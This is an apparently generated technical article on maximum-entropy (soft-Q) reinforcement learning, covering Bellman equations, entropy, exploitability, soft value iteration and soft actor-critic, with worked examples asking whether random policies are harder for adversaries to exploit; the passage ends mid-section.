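# Maximum-entropy (soft-Q) reinforcement learning and whether random policies are harder to exploit

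## Policies, values, entropy and exploitability

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent also aims to keep its choice of action as random as the reward allows. Some people who use the method argue that rewarding an agent for acting randomly makes it harder for an adversary to predict, and so harder to exploit.

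Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an autonomous agent at a simulated checkpoint to find out whether an approaching stranger is harmless or hostile. A hostile stranger may act harmlessly to mislead the agent. They used soft-Q learning, a maximum-entropy algorithm, arguing that it makes the agent's actions less predictable and the agent therefore less exploitable. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, make the same argument more generally, expecting agents that randomise to be "harder to exploit".

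The claim that random policies are harder to exploit relates entropy to exploitability. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are, and exploitability measures how much the agent can lose to an opponent who plays perfectly against it. Both definitions use the standard model of an agent that acts over time.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance that this action leads to state $s'$. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

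Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks actions in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. A stochastic policy draws one from a probability distribution, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the theory, score a policy with two functions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$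 is the same sum if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. Each function determines the other:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

These are the Bellman equations for a given policy. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies a similar equation in which a maximum over actions replaces the average:

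$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') \Big].$$

$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation does not give $V^*$ directly. Value iteration starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats until the values converge.

Suppose a robot digs for samples at two sites. At site A, it can dig, which earns 0.5 and leaves it at A, or drive to site B, which takes one step and earns nothing. At B it can only dig, which earns 1 each time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a first guess of zero everywhere, the sweeps run as follows.

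| Sweep | Dig at A | Drive to B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 8.60 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

In the first two sweeps, digging has the higher value at A because the calculation covers too few future steps. From the third sweep on, driving has the higher value. The last row gives the optimal action values at A, 8.6 for digging and 9 for driving, and the best policy is to take the action with the larger value.

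Value iteration always converges, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a first guess within the possible range of values, Belomestny and colleagues bound the error after $k$ sweeps by $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. In the robot's case the bound is about 0.05 after fifty sweeps, and the error in the value of B equals the bound at every sweep. Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, but Q-learning, from which soft-Q learning takes its name, can make the corresponding updates from experience without them.

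### Why a deterministic policy is enough

The robot has no reason to randomise in this problem. If it tossed a coin at A on every step to decide between digging and driving, the value of A would be about 8.64, compared with 9 if it drove immediately.

The same holds for every MDP of this kind, and the first Bellman equation shows why. The value of a state under a stochastic policy is a weighted average of action values, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Moving all the probability onto the best action therefore never lowers the value of that state. Since it does not lower the value of any state that leads there either, one can repeat the change state by state until no randomness is left. Where two actions tie, every mixture of them is equally good, but no mixture beats picking one and staying with it. (With $\gamma = 0.5$ the robot's two options at A do tie, at 1 each.)

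The result is old and well established, and *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof that an optimal policy exists in every finite MDP with a discount factor below one. The theorem needs extra conditions for larger state and action spaces. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a version in which, under those conditions, if any optimal policy exists, then so does a deterministic one that does not change over time.

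One limit of the theorem is that it applies only when the agent can see the state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) considers agents that react only to their current observation, and guarantees a deterministic choice only at observations that identify the state. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar may never find the cookie, while an agent that picks at random will eventually find it.

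However, partial observation is a weaker reason for randomness when the agent has a memory. An agent that remembers opening the left jar can open the right one next, without choosing at random. Shen and How's checkpoint agent has this kind of memory, because it keeps a running probability that the stranger is hostile. They note that standard planning under partial observation yields a deterministic policy if the agent has a reasonably accurate model of the stranger. Their argument for randomness depends on the model being wrong about some strangers.

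The theorem also requires the environment to stay fixed. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) points out that an MDP treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. An opponent that adapts to the policy does not meet this requirement.

Outside these exceptions, a bonus for randomness pulls the agent away from the best policy, so it needs a separate justification. Eysenbach and Levine examine three common ones and find them all inadequate. Randomness helps the agent explore, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce stochastic policies, and many maximum-entropy papers evaluate a deterministic version of the learned policy. The second justification derives the method from probabilistic inference, but taken literally, the derivation leads to a risk-seeking agent. The third is that entropy smooths the optimisation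 problem, which doesn't explain why a solution to a smoother but different problem should be a good solution to the original. Protection from adversaries is another possible justification. The designer could switch off randomness used for exploration or smoothing after training, but an agent that relies on being unpredictable must keep acting randomly in use.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ over actions is

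$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An agent that always picks the same action has zero entropy. With $n$ actions, entropy reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ when the agent chooses uniformly. For two actions, a 0.5/0.5 split gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats and a 0.9/0.1 split gives 0.325. A policy's entropy can differ from state to state, so maximum-entropy methods add up the expected entropy over the states the agent visits.

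A policy's entropy depends only on the probabilities of its actions. An agent that takes a good action 90% of the time and a disastrous one 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and so does an agent that takes the disastrous action 90% of the time and the good one 10% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

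The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The divergence of a 0.9/0.1 policy from a 0.5/0.5 policy is 0.368 nats, while the reverse is 0.511 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. A policy's divergence from the uniform policy equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's own entropy. For the 0.9/0.1 policy, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Rewarding an agent for entropy is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to penalizing its divergence from the uniform policy.

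### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A zero-sum Markov game extends the MDP to this case. The reward and the next state depend on both players' actions, and one player tries to maximize the reward while the other tries to minimize it. If the opponent has only one action, the game is an ordinary MDP. Littman took the model from game theory, where it was already well studied, and used it in place of the MDP for reinforcement learning.

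*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) defines a best response in a Markov game as a policy that is optimal against the other player's policy. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the opponent's environment, so the opponent faces an MDP. The opponent's best response can then be deterministic, even when the agent's policy is random.

A minimax strategy has the highest possible worst-case payoff, which is called the value of the game. The theorem about deterministic policies does not extend to zero-sum Markov games. Every such game has a minimax-optimal policy, but in some, such as rock-paper-scissors, every optimal policy is stochastic. Littman attributes this to the agent's uncertainty about its opponent's current move. When players take turns, as in backgammon, some deterministic policy is optimal.

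Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the minimax guarantee. For a single strategy, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{o}\, u(\pi, o),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game, $o$ ranges over the opponent's strategies and $u$ is the agent's expected payoff. If the value is 0 and the policy earns −0.8 against its best response, the exploitability is 0.8. A minimax strategy has an exploitability of zero.

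Papers measure exploitability in different ways. Many score a pair of strategies, one for each player. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, while *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) divides that sum by the number of players. If the agent's policy has an exploitability of 0.8 and its opponent plays a minimax strategy, the pair scores 0.8 by the sum and 0.4 by the average. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing which convention each one follows.

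Finding an exact best response is often impractical in a large game, so researchers train a challenger to approximate one. Littman did this with a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning and two with minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the worst case and can learn to randomise. Then he froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. All four policies had won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Against their own challengers, the two Q-learning policies won none, and the minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. A true minimax policy would have broken even, which suggests that minimax-Q had not finished learning. A high win rate against a weak opponent therefore seems to be poor evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. Tests with trained challengers can also be misleading, because a challenger that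 learns badly makes the policy look safer than it is.

### Five kinds of adversary

"Adversary" covers opponents with very different powers, and the value of being unpredictable may depend on which of them the agent faces.

- An adversary who changes the reward chooses, from a permitted set, the reward function that will score the agent. In the version that Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analyse, it knows the agent's policy, including which states the policy tends to visit.
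- An adversary who changes the environment controls the transition probabilities, for instance by putting an obstacle in a robot's path. In Eysenbach and Levine's analysis it again knows the policy, and has a limited budget that it can spend on large changes in a few states or small changes in many.
- An opponent who studies a fixed policy controls only its own moves. It knows the probabilities with which the agent acts, from inspection or long observation, but not how the next random draw will fall.
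- An opponent who adapts in turn also controls only its own moves, but it revises them while the agent revises its policy. It knows how the agent has played so far, and what it learns goes out of date because, as Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, explain, each player's best response depends on what the others are doing.
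- An attacker who distorts observations or tries many times controls what the agent sees, or how often the agent has to face the same attack. It may know the policy in full, or only which of its earlier attempts failed.

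## The soft-Q objective and soft value iteration

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning leaves the MDP as it is and changes only the score that the agent tries to maximize. The new score adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) + \sigma H(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \big)\Big].$$

The softness parameter $\sigma$ is the amount of reward that one nat of entropy is worth. At $\sigma = 0$ the objective is the ordinary one. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\sigma$ by ten, so a value of $\sigma$ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

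The entropy term is inside the sum over time, so the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly now and for reaching states where it can later act randomly without losing much reward. This second effect distinguishes the method from simpler ways of adding noise to a policy.

### The best policy in one state

Suppose the agent knows the value $Q(a)$ of each action, with everything that happens afterwards already counted in. It has to choose probabilities $p(a)$ that maximize

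$$F(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) - \sigma \sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

The Boltzmann policy, which turns out to be the answer, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi_B(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\sigma)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(a')/\sigma).$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \sigma\ln\pi_B(a) + \sigma\ln Z$. Substituting this for $Q(a)$ in the objective leaves

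$$F(p) = \sigma\ln Z - \sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_B).$$

Only the KL divergence depends on $p$. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = \pi_B$. The Boltzmann policy is therefore the unique best choice, and the score it reaches is the soft value of the state:

$$V = \sigma \ln \sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\sigma).$$

Using a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ to make the probabilities sum to one leads to the same policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(a) - \sigma\ln p(a) - \sigma - \mu = 0$, so $p(a)$ must be proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\sigma)$. The derivation from Gibbs' inequality also shows that any other policy $p$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_B)$.

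With two actions worth 1 and 0 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the Boltzmann policy picks the better action with probability 0.881. Its expected reward is 0.881, and its entropy of 0.365 nats, multiplied by $\sigma$, adds 0.183, so the soft value is 1.063. Always taking the better action would give a soft value of 1, and choosing by coin toss would give 0.847.

The expression for $V$ is called log-sum-exp and is a softened maximum. With $n$ actions, it lies between the largest $Q$ and the largest $Q$ plus $\sigma\ln n$, reaching the upper limit when all the actions are equally good. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their $Q$ values divided by $\sigma$, so no action has zero probability. At $\sigma = 0.5$, an action whose value is 5 lower than another's is about 1/22,000 as likely.

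### Soft value iteration

In a full MDP the action values depend on what the agent will do later. Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with the log-sum-exp accounts for this, and gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma\ln\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma).$$

The value $V(s)$ includes the entropy bonus for the current state, but $Q(s,a)$ does not, because the agent has already chosen $a$.

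Soft value iteration applies these two equations repeatedly, in the same way as ordinary value iteration. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove that it converges, using an argument that they credit to earlier work. Suppose two tables of action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any entry. Then for every state

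$$\sigma\ln\sum_a e^{Q_1(s,a)/\sigma} \;\le\; \sigma\ln\sum_a e^{(Q_2(s,a)+\varepsilon)/\sigma} \;=\; \varepsilon + \sigma\ln\sum_a e^{Q_2(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

The same holds with the tables swapped, so the soft values also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, so after one sweep the two tables differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.

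A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below one is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. The proof does not depend on the size of $\sigma$, so the guaranteed convergence rate is the same as for ordinary value iteration. The optimal policy is now unique, however, because the entropy bonus favours giving equal probability to tied actions.

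The contraction shows that the equations have a solution. To show that this solution also maximizes the objective, take any policy $\pi$, compute its soft action values, and replace $\pi$ in every state with the Boltzmann policy for those values. By the single-state result, following the new policy for one step and $\pi$ afterwards is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. Repeating this comparison at each later step shows that the new policy is at least as good from every state. The procedure leaves a policy unchanged only if it is the Boltzmann policy for its own soft values, and these values then satisfy the soft Bellman equations.

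In a simple example with one state, the agent has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and both return it to that state. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a first guess of $V = 0$, the sweeps are as follows.

| Sweep | Q of the better action | Q of the worse action | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 2.88 |
| Limit | 10.57 | 9.57 | 10.63 |

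Each sweep computes $0.9V + 1.063$, so the distance to the limit shrinks by exactly a tenth every time. The gap between the two actions is 1 in every row, so the policy settles immediately and takes the better action with probability 0.881. The final value of 10.63 consists of 8.81 from expected reward and 1.83 from the entropy bonus (the parts are rounded). An agent that always took the better action would earn a reward of 10, so randomness lowers this agent's expected reward by 1.19.

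Without discounting, the contraction argument fails because multiplying by $\gamma = 1$ does not shrink the differences between value estimates. If every episode ends after a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step still gives the exact soft values.

### A branching choice

The loop does not show the effect of future entropy, because both actions lead to the same state. Suppose instead that an agent chooses between two branches. Branch A leads to a state with four actions that each earn a reward of 1, and branch B leads to a state with a single action that earns 1.5. Choosing a branch earns no reward, the episode ends after the second action, and there is no discounting.

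An ordinary agent picks B, since 1.5 is more than 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the soft value of the state behind branch A is

$$0.5\ln(4e^{1/0.5}) = 1 + 0.5\ln 4 = 1.69.$$

Branch B offers no further choices, so its soft value is just its reward, 1.5. The Boltzmann policy for these two values takes branch A with probability 0.595. This lowers the expected reward to 1.20, from 1.5 for always taking branch B, but yields an expected 1.50 nats of entropy over the two steps, which adds 0.75 to the objective. The two branches have equal soft values when $1 + \sigma\ln 4 = 1.5$, at $\sigma = 0.36$, and the policy prefers branch A above that temperature and branch B below it.

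By contrast, Boltzmann exploration, a common way of making a learning agent try different actions, uses ordinary Q-learning and applies a softmax (the Boltzmann formula) to the learned Q-values only to choose actions. Its Q-values for the branches are 1 and 1.5, because the maximum over four actions worth 1 is 1. It therefore never favours branch A, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

| σ | Soft value of A | Probability of A, maximum-entropy | Probability of A, Q-learning with softmax |
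|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 0.36 | 1.50 | 0.499 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.595 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0.708 | 0.378 |

When $\sigma$ is very large, the softmax agent chooses evenly between the branches, while the maximum-entropy agent takes A with a probability close to 0.8 because it chooses evenly among the five complete paths, four of which go through A. Haarnoja and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, noting that Boltzmann exploration greedily maximizes entropy at the current step, while the full objective maximizes the entropy of the whole trajectory.

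The path probabilities give the same answer. When transitions are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, the optimal policy follows each complete path with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the path through B has probability 0.405 and each path through A has probability 0.149. The path through B is still the most likely single path, and A is more likely overall only because four paths go through it.

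This counting of paths can be a problem for agents that build an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. Earlier researchers had objected that a maximum-entropy agent would overproduce objects that it can build in many different orders. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by adding a reward at each step to offset the number of routes to the same object.

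The bonus also depends on how the designer defines the actions. If the single action available after B were split into four actions with the same effect, the soft value of B would rise to 2.19 and the probability of A would drop to 0.269. Yet the outcome of the agent's second move would be no harder for an opponent to predict. Higher entropy in the objective therefore does not necessarily make an adversary more uncertain about anything that matters to it.

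Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on divergence from the uniform policy can change the optimal policy. The two differ by $\sigma\ln n$ in a state with $n$ actions. If every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, this difference is constant and the optimal policy is the same. In this example, however, $n$ is four after A and one after B, and the penalty would give branch A a soft value of 1 and a probability of 0.269. The penalty also extends naturally to non-uniform reference policies.

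### Learning soft values from experience

Like ordinary Q-learning, soft Q-learning uses samples in place of the transition probabilities. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent updates one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma\sigma\ln\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s',a')/\sigma) - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. In the one-state loop, with all entries at zero and $\eta = 0.1$, taking the better action gives an estimate of $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5\ln 2 = 1.31$, and the entry moves to 0.13. Because the formula itself averages over the next actions, the agent can gather this experience without following the Boltzmann policy, which makes the method off-policy.

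Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced an update of this kind under the name G-learning. They write it in terms of costs and a penalty for leaving a simple prior policy, which is uniform in their examples. They prove that the table converges to the optimal soft values with probability one, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state and action and that the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. (The rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.)

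Fox and colleagues softened the update to reduce overestimation, not to defend against adversaries. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over noisy estimates, so it tends to select ones that are too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. A softer maximum relies less on the highest estimate. Fox and colleagues reduce the softness as the estimates improve, so G-learning gradually turns into ordinary Q-learning. The randomness in their method helps during training, but little of it remains in the finished policy.

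When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the action values. If the number of actions is small, little else changes. In the version that Tiapkin and colleagues call SoftDQN, the agent stores its experience and trains the network on random batches of it to match $r + \gamma V(s')$. A second copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, supplies $V(s')$ so that the target does not shift with every update.

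Continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, are harder. The sum inside the log-sum-exp becomes an integral over all possible actions, which has no closed form when $Q$ is a neural network. Drawing an action from the Boltzmann policy is also difficult, because the network gives the relative probability of any action but no direct way of sampling one. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can even be negative. A uniform choice over an interval of length 0.1 has −2.30 nats.)

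Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues' 2017 algorithm, the one that popularised the name soft Q-learning, addresses this with a second network that turns random noise into actions. It repeats the following steps:

1. Feed noise and the current state into the sampling network to get an action, carry it out, and store the result in memory.
2. Draw a batch of past transitions. For each next state, estimate the soft value from a set of sampled actions, weighting each one by the inverse of the probability of drawing it.
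3. Adjust the Q-network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $r + \gamma V(s')$.
4. Adjust the sampling network so that its actions come closer to the Boltzmann distribution for the current $Q$.
5. At regular intervals, copy the current networks into the slower versions that supply the targets.

The fourth step uses Stein variational gradient descent, which pushes each action in a sampled group towards higher values of $Q$ while also pushing the actions apart. Without this repulsion, the actions would all collapse onto a peak of $Q$, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains a deterministic policy.

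In a simple test, a point moves on a plane with four equally good goals around it. Soft Q-learning learned to reach all four, while DDPG learned to reach only one. In another test, a simulated swimming snake earns reward for speed in either direction, with a bonus for crossing a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run found the finish line, compared with 80% of the DDPG runs. In a maze with one blocked passage and one open one, the success rates were 100% and 60%. These results suggest that the method explores well and can retain several solutions. Haarnoja and colleagues also expect an agent that has several ways of doing a task to recover better from adversarial disturbances, but none of their experiments includes an adversary.

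### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning depends on how well the sampling network approximates the Boltzmann policy, and nothing guarantees a good approximation. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by fixing in advance a family of policies that are easy to sample from, typically Gaussian distributions, and looking only for the best policy within that family.

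The method alternates between two steps. The evaluation step estimates the soft values of the current policy, whatever it is, using

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - \sigma\ln\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The average of $-\ln\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's entropy, so no log-sum-exp is necessary. The improvement step moves the policy towards the Boltzmann distribution for those values, by choosing the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from it:

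$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,\cdot)/\sigma)}{Z(s)}\Big).$$

The normalising term $Z(s)$ does not depend on the new policy, so the minimization can omit it and avoid the difficult integral. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for finite action sets, no round lowers the soft values and the procedure converges to the best policy in the family.

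After each move in the environment, the practical algorithm makes one or more small updates to all its networks, rather than running either step to completion. A policy network (the "actor") outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Two Q-networks (the "critics") estimate the action values, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate to counter the upward bias that concerned Fox and colleagues. Another network tracks the soft value of each state, and a slowly moving average of it supplies the targets. To update the actor, the algorithm writes each action as a function of the state and random noise, so it can follow the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action directly.

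On simulated robots, soft actor-critic matched earlier algorithms, including soft Q-learning, on the easier tasks and beat them on the harder ones. On a humanoid with 21 controls, it gave similar results across runs, while a variant with a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus varied widely. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), presents entropy maximization as a source of stability and exploration. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts the method among the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

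Two features of soft actor-critic weaken any protection that its randomness might offer. First, its policy is a Gaussian, which has a single peak, so its randomness is mostly variation around one course of action. In the task with four goals, it could not divide its choices cleanly among four directions as soft Q-learning did. Second, Haarnoja and colleagues recommend replacing the finished policy with its mean action, because this often earns more reward. An adversary then faces a deterministic policy.

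### Origins, and control as inference

The objective is older than any of these algorithms. *Soft Q(λ)* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) traces it to work on control by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006 and 2009. Todorov studied "linearly solvable" decision problems, in which a change of variable makes the Bellman equation linear. In the branching example, replacing $V$ with $z = \exp(V/\sigma)$ likewise turns the log-sum-exp into a plain sum, so $z$ at the first state is the sum of the contributions from the five paths.

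In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy to infer people's goals from their behaviour. People do not always act optimally, so a model that assigns some probability to every action fits them better than one in which they always choose the best action. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, which developed the principle further, is the usual citation for the objective. Fox and colleagues turned it into a learning rule and proved that the rule converges, and the 2017 algorithm extended it to neural networks and continuous actions.

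Control can also be treated as a problem of probabilistic inference. Levine (2018) gives the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls a key reference for the field. Levine adds to each time step a hypothetical yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is $\exp(r(s,a)/\sigma)$, with the rewards shifted by a constant so that none is positive. Levine then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

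If transitions are deterministic, Bayes' rule gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\sigma)$, which is the path rule from the branching example. Working backwards from the last step gives the probability that all remaining steps from a given state are optimal. The logarithm of this probability, multiplied by $\sigma$, is the soft value, up to constants that depend on the actions' prior probabilities. The Boltzmann policy then follows from Bayes' rule without any mention of entropy.

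The correspondence breaks down when transitions are random. Supposing that every step was optimal is then also evidence that the agent was lucky, and the calculation gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sigma\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\exp(V(s')/\sigma)$$

instead of an average over next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. Its average value is 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula gives 1.66, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain 1.5. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it has some control over the dynamics. An adversary who controls part of the environment would presumably benefit from that kind of optimism.

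Levine fixes this with structured variational inference, which holds the transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy adapt. This restores the ordinary average over next states, and with it the soft Bellman equations. The result is exactly the maximum-entropy objective, which has no built-in preference for gambles. However, this constraint is not part of the original inference problem, so the inference interpretation is a weaker argument for the objective than it first appears.

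### Learning over several steps

The basic soft Q-learning update carries reward information back only one step, so a reward ten steps away takes ten separate updates to affect the current state's value estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning has long used multi-step methods to speed this up, and Mahajan and Seymour extend them to soft values.

A multi-step estimate depends on the actions the agent took. An earlier method by Schulman and colleagues (2017) adds up the rewards and subtracts a KL penalty at each step, but the result is unbiased only if the agent was following the Boltzmann policy. If the agent explores in some other way or learns from old data, the estimate needs a correction. Importance sampling, a standard correction, reweights the experience by how likely the Boltzmann policy was to produce it, but it requires knowing the probabilities with which the agent acted and can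 make the estimates very noisy.

Soft Q(λ) uses a different correction, called a tree backup. At each later state, the estimate keeps the full soft value, which already covers all the available actions and the entropy bonus. It then adjusts only the part that belongs to the action the agent took, in proportion to the Boltzmann probability of that action. Because the soft value already includes the penalties, the separate KL terms cancel. Each step contributes the one-step error

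$$\delta_k = r_{k+1} + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - Q(s_k,a_k),$$

and an error further along the path counts for less if the Boltzmann policy was unlikely to take the actions leading there. An action with a Boltzmann probability of 0.1 cuts the influence of everything after it to a tenth. The parameter $\lambda$ in the name, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how quickly credit fades with distance. At $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to one-step soft Q-learning.

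Mahajan and Seymour expect the method to learn stably from any kind of behaviour, but they give only derivations and no experiments, so this is untested. Even if it does, its target is still the Boltzmann policy for the chosen $\sigma$, and reaching that policy sooner doesn't make it any harder to exploit.

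## What the softness parameter does

The softness parameter σ determines how large a difference in value must be to have much effect on the agent's behaviour, because the Boltzmann probabilities depend only on value gaps divided by σ. For two actions whose values differ by 1, the better one has probability 0.982 at σ = 0.25, 0.731 at σ = 1 and 0.562 at σ = 4. The policy approaches the greedy policy of ordinary reinforcement learning as σ shrinks to zero, and a uniform policy as σ grows.

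Both limits need a qualification when actions lead to different states, because the action values include σ times the future entropy. Suppose every action in the earlier branching example, with four actions behind branch A and one behind branch B, earned 1 instead. Branch A's value would then be σ ln 4 higher than branch B's, so the agent would take branch A with probability 0.8 at every σ. In general, a very small σ selects the most random of the policies that earn the most reward, and a very large σ selects the policy with the most total entropy. This highest-entropy policy is uniform in every state if all states offer the same number of actions and the process never ends.

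Rescaling the rewards acts like changing σ. At σ = 0.5, for example, doubling every reward raises the probability of the better action from 0.881 to 0.982. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* notes that rewards also change in size as the policy improves during training, so a σ that works well at the start may not suit later stages. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a paper on underwater vehicles, points out that users of the original soft actor-critic controlled the randomness indirectly by scaling the reward.

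For their checkpoint agent, Shen and How tried several values of σ and chose 0.25 because it gave stable training and decent performance. Part of that agent's reward is the negative entropy of its belief about the stranger, which can vary by at most ln 2. At σ = 0.25, a value difference of ln 2 makes the better action 16 times as likely as the worse one. An agent trained to be unpredictable may therefore still be fairly predictable whenever one action is clearly more informative than the others.

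### How much reward the randomness costs

The limits on the soft value given earlier follow from the fact that a sum of $n$ exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times as large:

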